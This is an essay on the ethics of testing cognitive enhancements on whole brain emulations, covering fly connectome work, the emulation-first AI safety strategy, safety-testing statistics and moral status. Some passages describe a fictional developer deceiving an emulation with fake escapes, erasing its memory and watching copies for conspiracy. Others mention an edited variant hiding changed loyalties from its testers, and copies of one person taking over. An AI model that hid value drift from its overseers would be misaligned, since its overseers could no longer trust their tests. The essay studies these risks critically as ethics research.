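# The Ethics of Experimenting on Emulated Minds to Develop Enhancements

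## Brain emulation and the plan to reach it before advanced AI

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain did. Nobody has yet made one of any animal. Neuroscientists want emulations so they can study the brain and test treatments. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hope to have emulated people help make AI safe before AI systems surpass humans. They have also considered improving the emulated people by altering their brains, but finding out whether an alteration improves a mind requires trying it on one.

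The standard technical account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and divides the job into scanning, translation and simulation. The person or animal whose brain is scanned is called the original, and present methods work only on a dead brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. In translation, software traces every neuron from section to section and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another). Translation also has to supply what the images mostly lack, such as the properties of each cell type and the strength of each synapse. In simulation, a program updates the state of every neuron from moment to moment,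 while a simulated body or a robot turns the model's motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back.

### Emulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom call a model of a brain an "emulation" only if it reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its outputs. They describe a brain with state x, input I and output O by the rules x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same output for the same input, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so two runs that start from slightly different states will diverge, and no model can meet the strict standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The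 model's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

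Developers adjust ordinary AI systems until they perform well, whatever their internal arrangement, so these systems are not models of anyone. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* uses a maze to contrast this with emulation. An AI agent succeeds if it gets through the maze efficiently, while an emulated animal succeeds if its neurons fire in the patterns and rhythms of the living one, however well it does in the maze. Some computer models of brains don't aim at emulation either. Stanford researchers, for example, plan a "digital twin" of the human brain, which they will train on data gathered over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). This model would be fitted to recordings rather than reconstructed from one person's wiring.

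Sandberg and Bostrom also grade how successful an emulation is. A model that only produces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, ranks low. A model with the full range of human behaviour and learning ranks higher, and an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain, ranks higher still. They list conscious experience and personal identity as further grades but do not examine them. All of this assumes scale separation, their term for the idea that below some size, fine detail stops mattering to what happens above it, much as the logic of a computer does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. Most workshop participants put the cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells. If brains have no such cut-off, emulation may be infeasible.

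### Operations on a running mind

An emulation would be a stored file and a running program, so experimenters could start several copies, each a separate instance with its own experiences from the moment of copying. On hardware that ran it at a hundred times human speed, a copy would live through a subject-year, one year of experience for that copy, in under four days. Experimenters could pause or delete a copy, or save its state as a checkpoint and restart it from there as often as they liked. They could also make an edit, a deliberate change to a copy's structure or settings, in this case meant to improve its abilities. An edited copy is called a variant.

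In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined an emulated person saving a copy of themselves at a moment of peak productivity and restoring it when the mood passes. Salamon added that a Big Brother could use the same method to keep people's goals from changing.

Experimenters could test an edit meant to let a person hold more items in mind at once by saving a volunteer's emulation as a checkpoint and starting two copies from it. They would strengthen certain connections in one copy and give both the same tests. The copies share the same memories up to the checkpoint, so only the edit and some random noise separate them. Because of the noise, one pair would prove little, and the experimenters would want many. In a drug trial, the control group consists of other people, and no doctor can return a patient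 to the state before the dose. With emulations, the experimenters can end the run, go back to the checkpoint and try a slightly different setting within the hour. Going back does not undo what the edited copy lived through during the run.

### The field in late 2026

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 or so neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot emulate the worm. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. One reason, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is that neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. As a result, when researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and tracked the signals, the routes often differed from those the diagram predicts. Recordings of neural activity could fill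 the gap, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and the figure for the worm is about half.

Most of the recent progress has been on the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation built from a fly connectome of more than 125,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that every neuron had the same parameters, and that the strength of a connection was its synapse count times a single constant. Despite these simplifications, when its sugar sensors were switched on, the model correctly predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

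In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and a video of the fly walking, grooming and eating spread online as the first "upload". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system. A handful of the brain's output neurons control movement routines already built into the body model, the team chose the mappings by hand, and learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the body was so thoroughly programmed that even a random number generator controlling it could pass for a fly.

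A better connection between brain and body requires a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, presents such a map for a male fly. HHMI Janelia had already announced the map in October 2025, in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). It covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Even with AI doing much of the tracing, the work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. There is also a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord.

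Researchers disagree about what such a map can do in a body. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the female map without training. Their fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the wiring, keeping only each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached 18 per cent. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the published navigation loop and traced its success to a hand-written steering rule. The network supplied that rule with a single number for how attractive the odour was. The real wiring may well get that number right where shuffled wiring gets it wrong, but that is a much simpler task than finding a way around obstacles. In Muñoz Arias's own runs of both maps, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis, and a leg joint resisted being pushed. The fly never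 held itself upright, and it tipped over with all six legs on the ground.

The odour signals show how much a brain map leaves undetermined. In a living fly, any one odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which belong to the fly's centre for learning about smells. In Minnick and colleagues' network, 68 per cent fired, and the share fell to a realistic level only after they cut the output of one class of synapse to about a seventh of its initial value.

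The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (December 2025) stated that there was no validated working model of any brain, not even one with a few hundred neurons. The fly work of 2026 does not change that. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to compare it with recordings from the specific brain it copies, and such data are only starting to appear. Januszewski and Jain mention a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish.

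A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the male fly map contains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion. Forecasts vary widely. The McGovern Institute cites estimates that a map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a proposal by Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome that a scan of every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost under $100 million.

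### The emulation-first strategy

Sandberg and Bostrom laid out a technical route from emulating worms and insects, through mice and larger mammals, to emulating humans. They kept ethics and social consequences off the workshop's agenda. Salamon and Shulman asked whether achieving human emulation before advanced AI would make the world safer. They reasoned that an AI able to do research could copy and improve itself quickly, that a powerful system would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most such large-scale rearrangements would kill us. Salamon compared designing a system whose goals leave room for people to threading a needle.

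An emulation is a copy of a specific person and starts out with that person's values, so nobody has to design its goals. Salamon therefore calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI. People have long experience of what other people want and what keeps them in check, so they could prepare many of the safety measures before the first emulation runs. Emulated researchers would then work on AI, and if they ran at high speed, even a short lead over rivals could give them a long period for careful study.

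A familiar kind of mind can still be dangerous. Salamon conceded this with a slide of marching soldiers, and warned that a clan of copies of one person might take over. Experience with ordinary people is also a limited guide to a mind that exists in a thousand copies and thinks a hundred times faster than its neighbours, since no human has ever been in that position.

Salamon was least certain about whether emulation could come first. The brain imaging and computational neuroscience that emulation needs would also help people build brain-like AI, and might help with that more than with emulation. The Foresight Institute supported the strategy only if AI won't arrive very soon, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry doesn't create other risks or ethical problems. The fruit fly emulation still tips over, so the first two conditions look hard to meet unless AI does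 much of the neuroscience. Salamon raised a version of this in which a partly controlled AI produces the emulations, which then build the more advanced AI.

Enhancement is a way to make emulations more useful. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code because it is tangled and nobody designed it to be upgraded. But evolution improved the brain by trying variations, and people could do the same with emulations, then immediately copy any version that works to every available machine. Salamon warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". This is a problem for the strategy because the case for trusting emulations rests on their being human, and an edit that makes one cleverer may also change what it cares about.

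Researchers would have little theory to help them avoid harmful edits. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people could build an emulation from a list of its parts and the local rules by which they interact, without learning how these produce intelligence or consciousness. The team behind the working-memory edit might therefore know exactly which synapses it had strengthened without knowing how this would affect the volunteer's temper or loyalties. It would have to run and observe perhaps thousands of variants, first of emulated animals and then of emulated people. Some edits would damage or distress the variants, and each human variant would have been an exact copy of a volunteer moments earlier. This raises the question of what researchers may do to emulated minds to learn how to improve them.

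## Why finding a safe edit could take thousands of trial runs

Working memory lets a person hold a phone number in mind while dialling it. Geneticists have already improved it in mice. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* describes mice that make extra NR2B, part of a receptor that helps synapses grow stronger with use. The mice had to remember which arm of a T-shaped maze they had just visited and then choose the other one. After a one-minute wait, the altered mice chose correctly 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for ordinary mice and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

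The alteration also made some pain worse. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the altered mice reacted like ordinary mice in tests of brief pain, but more strongly after inflammation. A laboratory that tested only memory and brief pain would have missed this effect.

### One change, many effects

Pain is one of several side effects found in mice with enhanced memory. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) reviewed 47 kinds of mutant mice with better memory. Most changes to genes that are active in the brain make memory worse, and several of the changes that improved it caused other problems. Mice without the protein FKBP12 remembered a frightening place better than ordinary mice did, but they struggled to relearn a water maze after the escape platform had moved, and they kept burying marbles. Another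 protein, p25, improved learning when mice produced it briefly but impaired learning when they produced it for longer.

Theory predicted poorly which changes would help. Lee also lists 13 mouse mutants whose synapses strengthen more than normal, which should improve memory, but 12 of them did worse than ordinary mice on at least one memory test. The working-memory edit, which strengthens certain connections, is based on the same kind of reasoning.

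Lee attributes some of the side effects to imprecise tools, because most of these mutations affect at least the whole forebrain. The extra NR2B, for instance, also appeared in areas that process pain. Experimenters could edit an emulation one synapse at a time and leave the pain areas alone, but that helps only if the synapses behind working memory do little else. In an online exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that the brain is highly modular, because a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that one such result does not make the brain any more modular than most software, and that old software is notoriously hard to rework. Smigrodzki's example also involves movement, and working memory is probably harder to isolate because reading, planning and conversation all draw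 on it.

Evolutionary reasoning can at least help to choose candidates. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, advise anyone proposing an enhancement to ask why humans have not already evolved it. For some edits to emulations, a good answer is that human evolution faced limits that don't apply to a computer: the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Such an answer makes an edit more promising but doesn't prove it safe, and some harms take decades to appear. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the ε4 variant of the APOE gene, which protects against diarrhoea in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. Researchers who followed carriers only to the age of thirty would see the benefit but not the harm.

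Geneticists looking for ways to raise intelligence can compare billions of living people who already differ. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that people who want to improve an emulation have no such evidence to draw on. They have to work out what makes a brain think better, largely by testing changes.

### Searching for an edit that works

Suppose the team behind the working-memory edit has 200 candidates, which differ in the connections they strengthen and by how much. The numbers for this edit are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The team tries each candidate on 20 copies for one subjective month. A trial run is one period of running one variant, so this makes 4,000 trial runs and about 333 subject-years of experience.

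The team would probably need more runs after this. If its test lets through one useless edit in 20 by luck, about ten of 200 useless edits will look promising. The team has to test all the promising edits again on fresh copies to find out which ones work. It may then want to combine them, and ten working edits can be combined in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more. The team can't predict the effect of a combination by adding up the separate effects. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, changed several properties of model circuits at once and found that the effects of the single changes combined nonlinearly.

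Testing an edit on 20 copies is enough to detect a large improvement, but it can easily miss a rare harm. If an edit causes a breakdown in one run out of 50, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 20 copies will break down.

### Showing that the edit is safe

For the safety test, the team takes its best edit and runs it many more times, hoping to see no serious harm at all. Suppose the edit causes serious harm in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, meaning that harm in one makes harm in another no more or less likely. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The team wants the highest harm rate that could still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, so it solves

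(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports an operation with no complications. A hundred operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate of 3 per cent.

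The team needs about 3,000 runs without serious harm to lower the upper bound on the rate of serious harm to 1 in 1,000. An edit that seriously harms at least 1 variant in 1,000 would pass that test at most one time in 20. If each run lasts five subjective years, the runs total 15,000 subject-years, 45 times as much experience as the first round of the search.

A good edit can also fail this test. An edit with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times safer than the team requires, but it has only about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999^3000) of getting through 3,000 runs without harm. If the team decided in advance to tolerate one harmed variant, it would need about 4,750 runs to reach the same bound, and the good edit would pass 92 per cent of the time. If the team instead adjusts the edit after a harm, it must start counting again, because the adjusted edit is a new one.

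*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on such cautious bounds and recommends that researchers also use what they already know. If similar edits had done no harm, the team might treat that record as worth 2,000 clean runs and carry out only 1,000 more. But past experience can also count against an edit. Given what happened to the mice, a team that had never edited a human emulation might reasonably want more than 3,000 clean runs.

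The rule also covers only the harms the team detects. If its tests catch half of all serious harms, 3,000 apparently clean runs give a bound of 1 in 500. A five-year run also can't reveal a harm that first appears in year thirty. Following 3,000 variants for fifty years each would take 150,000 subject-years. Faster hardware would shorten the team's wait, but the variants would still live through every year. Stopping a run at the first sign of distress would spare a variant some of that time, but the team would learn less about late harms.

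### Copies of one person are not many people

Because of random noise, copies of one volunteer lead slightly different lives after the checkpoint. Running 3,000 of them can therefore show how often the edit harms that volunteer starting from that checkpoint, but not how often it harms people in general. Suppose the edit harms everyone with some hidden quirk of wiring and no one else, and that 1 person in 20 has the quirk. A single volunteer probably won't have it, and in that case all 3,000 runs will show no harm. The team would then report a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 for an edit that harms 1 person in 20.

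Neuroscientists have good reason to expect such quirks. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, describes two model networks that fire in the same pattern although their ion channels and synapses have very different properties. Blocking one type of channel could disturb one network without affecting the other. Onasch and Gjorgjieva studied a large family of model circuits and found that circuits with similar behaviour sometimes reacted very differently to the same change. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* describes increasing evidence that people also differ in how brain structure maps onto function.

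Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If the team runs m copies of each original, then N runs are worth roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r measures how similarly copies of one person respond to the edit, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identically). If r is 0.5, 3,000 runs made up of 100 copies each of 30 originals are worth about 59 independent ones, and the bound on the harm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. To be sure of the 1 in 1,000 bound whatever r is, the team would need 3,000 originals with one copy each. The total would still be 15,000 subject-years, but the team would have to scan and emulate 3,000 different brains.

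An emulation project might not need to know how an edit affects people in general. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. A project like that could test the edit separately on copies of each person it planned to use, and those copies would be exactly the right subjects. With 300 people, if results from one didn't carry over to the next, the tests would take 4.5 million subject-years.

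### The story of Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) also gives totals in the millions, in a fictional case. In the story, AI systems cause a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, and governments ban anything more advanced than GPT-7, the leading system of 2030. By 2080, emulation looks like the most promising route to human-level AI. A company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and collected brain scans from thousands of human volunteers.

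OpenMind's first human emulation, Emma, is a composite of these volunteers, with many of her settings averaged across their brains. At first she barely functions. Bernard's work suggests why an average brain might not work. Both 2 and −2 are square roots of 4, but their average, 0, is not. OpenMind's engineers adjust Emma by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. She thinks coherently only after another million years or so.

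OpenMind then tries to make her goals safe. It places her in virtual situations where her values conflict with humanity's interests. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, tweaks her settings and tests her again. Often it tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, where she seems able to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so she has no time to form plans against it.

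The company also wants her to work hard. Emma's performance drops sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset, so OpenMind keeps returning her to earlier, more productive states. For office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A largely automated process removes unwanted patterns of thought, partly by making her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever they occur. To check that her new goals will persist through hardship, OpenMind puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

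This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years of real time. Customers can then hire Emma for supervised tasks. Meanwhile, OpenMind places many copies of her together in closed virtual worlds and watches to see whether they conspire. After about 10 billion more subjective years of tests, it releases her for general use, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

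Bradley and Saad use the story to set out ten ways in which such a process could wrong an emulation, not as a prediction. The story is about shaping values, although OpenMind also improves Emma's memory and speed. Each copy of a volunteer starts out as a functioning person, so the working-memory edit would not need millions of years to produce a coherent mind. But its developers would go through the same cycle of trial and reset, because they could not predict the effects of a change either.

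Researchers would also have to test their variants under hardship. The mice's extra sensitivity to pain appeared only after inflammation, and an edited person might do well in a quiet laboratory but be unable to cope after a death in the family. The only direct way to find out is to put variants through an experience that feels like such a loss.

The team would also have to check the variants' values. Benson-Tilsen considers a drift in values much more likely with emulation than with other ways of raising intelligence. A variant whose loyalties had changed might hide this if it knew it was being tested. OpenMind avoids this by deceiving Emma about where she is, and the working-memory team might feel it had to do the same to copies of its own volunteers.

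## When a simulated brain counts as a subject, and whether tests can avoid creating one

The team behind the working-memory edit can wrong its variants only if they have moral status. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) explain in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. A microscope has no moral status, so someone who smashes one wrongs its owner but not the microscope.

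Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is one possible basis for moral status. It is a little narrower than consciousness, which includes neutral experiences such as seeing a grey wall. Personhood also requires the ability to reason, make plans and think of oneself as one individual with a past and a future. A mouse is probably sentient but is not a person. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* points out that the capacity for pain and pleasure matters most on a broadly utilitarian view, and rational capacities on a broadly Kantian one.

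If a variant is sentient, hurting it needs a justification. If it is also a person, it can object to the experiment, and deceiving it may wrong it even when it feels no pain. An emulated volunteer would reason and plan much as the original did, so most of the doubt is about whether it would feel anything. On the Kantian view, it might have moral status even if it felt nothing.

### Would a faithful emulation be conscious?

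Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. In their view, experience depends on the computations a system carries out, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. The best-known argument for this, which appears in *WHAT IS A MIND?*, is a thought experiment in which surgeons swap a small piece of a patient's brain for a gadget that responds to every signal exactly as the piece did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient behaves normally and reports that coffee smells the same. If the smell had vanished, the patient would be wrong about it while thinking clearly, which seems absurd. The surgeons then replace the other pieces one at a time until no tissue is left. If no step changed the patient's experience, the brain made of gadgets has the same experience.

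That brain is still a physical object wired like the original, whereas an emulation is a program. Critics often say that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that this depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness depends on how a system's internal states affect one another, then a computer whose own states affect one another in the same way has what matters for consciousness, even if people call it a simulation. Researchers could check this by changing the stored voltage of one simulated neuron and seeing whether the others respond as they would in the brain.

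Kanai and Ma's condition for consciousness excludes some simulations, such as a giant table that lists the volunteer's response to every possible series of inputs, because the table would match the volunteer's behaviour without the inner workings. An emulation copies the inner workings too, so it is a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot trained on the volunteer's diary.

People who think consciousness requires biology deny that a simulated brain could be conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide these views according to whether biology lets the brain process information in ways that a computer can't. If it doesn't, and living tissue matters simply because of what it is, then a patient with a digital implant might lose some experience while behaving and reporting exactly as before. Klatzmann and Doerig accept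 that this could be true but say no experiment could support it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only self-production, the process by which living things continually rebuild themselves, can maintain a real boundary between a subject and its surroundings. Klatzmann and Doerig raise a similar objection to appeals to self-production in general, asking which abilities it makes possible and how those abilities affect consciousness.

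Other biological views do make testable claims. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the idea that processes in the brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the whole computation. Brains would then lack the scale separation that emulation relies on. If so, the emulation would probably fail to think like the original, and the team would notice. A working emulation would therefore count against the idea, but it wouldn't refute it, because a program might reproduce reasoning and memory while missing whatever produces feeling. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form.

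Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives another reason for doubt. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. The hardware's physical connections determine Φ, whatever program is running. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch argue that a simulated brain would have no experience, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the computer. They suspect that the computer itself breaks up into many tiny units with very little Φ, because each of its circuit elements connects to only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a silicon brain with the right physical connections would be conscious. An emulation might therefore suffer on brain-like chips even if it would feel nothing on an ordinary server.

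*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement of neurons to challenge integrated information theory's verdict that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because they think an account of consciousness should help to explain why people talk about it. An emulated volunteer would complain of a headache for the same computational reasons as the original, but if the theory is right, the emulation would have no headache. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has also questioned the theory's verdict on computers, asking why no part of an ordinary computer could qualify as conscious.

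### Acting under uncertainty

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 technical account of emulation, proposed in 2014 that until we know whether an emulation is a subject, researchers should assume that it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Pinching the tail of an emulated mouse would then be as wrong as pinching a living mouse's tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy and applied it to emulated people too.

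Sandberg also thought that philosophers would learn something by building a human emulation and asking whether it felt conscious. They might not learn much, because a faithful emulation of someone who believes they are conscious will say yes whether or not it feels anything.

The rule is easy to follow for an unedited emulation, but an edit can give a variant feelings that are stronger than the original's or different in kind. The original's mental life is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging a variant's, but not an upper limit. The mice with extra NR2B felt some pains more strongly than ordinary mice, so a laboratory that treated emulations of them as ordinary mice would have underestimated the harm. Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", forms of suffering that people cannot undergo or even imagine.

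Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has moral interests. On present evidence, they consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance means developers must justify what they do to her. They compare this with harming people in comas who are probably conscious, which would be wrong even if the patients later turned out to have felt nothing.

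How much justification the developers need also depends on how many variants would suffer, for how long and how badly. A simple way to combine these is

expected harm = p × N × T × s,

where p is the probability that the variants can suffer, N is the number in distress, T is how many subjective years the distress lasts for each, and s is its intensity, from 0 for none to 1 for severe suffering. Bostrom and Shulman's view supports multiplying by N and T. They hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, and that running it faster does not reduce the experience.

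In the first round of the search for the working-memory edit, the team runs 4,000 variants for one subjective month each. Suppose a tenth of the variants are distressed for the whole month at an intensity of 0.5. Then N is 400, T is 1/12, and the variants go through the equivalent of about 17 years of severe suffering if they can suffer at all. The expected harm is about eight years if p is 50 per cent and two months if p is 1 per cent.

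Bradley and Saad call the expected harm enormous even at 1 per cent, but they are discussing Emma, whose tests take about 10 billion subjective years. Two months is a much smaller harm, and a good enough reason might outweigh it. The total rises if the team runs the full safety test on copies of 300 different people, which takes 900,000 runs of five years each. If the edit seriously harms 1 variant in 1,000 at the same intensity throughout, it causes 2,250 years of severe suffering, or 22.5 years in expectation at 1 per cent.

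The expected value does not show how the risk is distributed. The variants are all the same kind of system, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can, and the risk would not average out across them as it does across an insurer's customers. If the chance that they can suffer is 1 per cent, the team will almost certainly cause no suffering, but it might cause the entire 2,250 years. The formula also leaves out wrongs that cause no suffering, such as deception.

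If we multiply in this way, a large enough number of copies can make up for any probability, however tiny. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a pocket calculator suffers, the expected suffering of enough calculators would outweigh that of a person in agony. Many people conclude that tiny probabilities should not decide what we do. Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off would prevent this. Bradley and Saad mention 1 per cent as a relatively incautious choice and cite a proposal by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long to set it at 1 in 1,000. But any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a project just below it could run any number of copies.

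Bradley and Saad note that a 1 per cent risk is far above what people accept from airlines or drinks companies, so their argument doesn't depend on giving tiny probabilities decisive weight. The 1 per cent figure is easier to question, since nobody has a method for calculating it. Bradley and Saad consider biological views poorly motivated. Klatzmann and Doerig report that these views are gaining ground among scientists but find little evidence for them, which makes it hard to justify being more than 99 per cent sure that emulations feel nothing.

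### The virtual flies of September 2026

In September 2026, a new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system became popular with hobbyists, who connected models based on it to robots and video games. One video showed a virtual fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. According to Mineault, one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly.

Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one piece of music and made little use of visual input. In other projects, a separate trained program produced most of the behavior. The wiring map, like any other, also leaves out much of what a simulation needs.

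These facts make it unlikely that the demonstrations reproduce a fly's experiences, if flies have any. They don't prove that the programs feel nothing, since a badly copied brain might still have some experience of its own. Researchers are trying to collect the missing measurements and close the loop, and Mineault's reasons will weaken as they succeed.

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agreed that the models were unlikely to be sentient but still felt uneasy, because the map came from a living animal and there was a small chance that future sentient software would descend from it. Webb worried that people who showed no respect for a fly's brain might show none for a cat's or a human baby's. He didn't want the experiments to stop, but suggested that people begin to practise respect and gratitude in small ways.

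Sandberg's rule also allows the hobbyists to carry on, because it only requires them to treat a modelled fly like a living one. As Webb points out, scientists have bred and etherised many millions of living flies. The rule is much stricter when the original is a mouse or a person, but Webb worries that by the time those can be modelled, people will be used to treating such models as toys.

### Testing on less than a whole mind

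The team could avoid these questions by testing its edits on something that clearly has no experiences. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar worry, that an advanced AI might predict people's behaviour with models so detailed that they were themselves people, whom it would then delete. He proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test with two possible results, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test can return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, as long as it never clears a program that is a person. Its designers would need only a class of programs they could be sure were not people, rather than a complete theory of personhood.

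The team would need a stricter test, because an emulated mouse is not a person but may be able to suffer. Very small networks are the easiest to rule out as subjects. Sandberg told Live Science that he once wondered whether he had killed something by turning off a computer running a neural network, but decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he squashed when he walked across the floor. It is much less clear how large a network can be and still be safe to experiment on. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation, but they note that many theories, taken literally, allow very simple systems to be slightly conscious.

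Biologists face the same uncertainty with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2018 Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues considered the possibility of conscious organoids highly remote. The largest were about 4 millimetres across and had 2 to 3 million cells. But the group warned that a model becomes more ethically problematic as it gets closer to a working human brain, and that the signals doctors use to detect consciousness in adults may not work for such models.

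The group considered using anaesthetics to keep models in a coma-like state. An emulation team could do the same and still study how a synapse responds to a change, but it couldn't test working memory, because a brain in a coma isn't holding anything in mind.

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, points out that researchers could find the threshold of consciousness by deliberately creating conscious organoids, but these are what they want to avoid. If they don't look for the threshold, they may cross it by accident. McKeown expects useful research to move towards consciousness anyway, since researchers can learn only so much about brain disorders from single organoids and will connect them to one another and to sense organs. He accepts the risk for the sake of treating human disease, arguing in part that even a complex organoid would differ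 greatly from a person with a body and a full range of experiences. The working-memory team can't make this argument about its variants, which start with all of a volunteer's memories.

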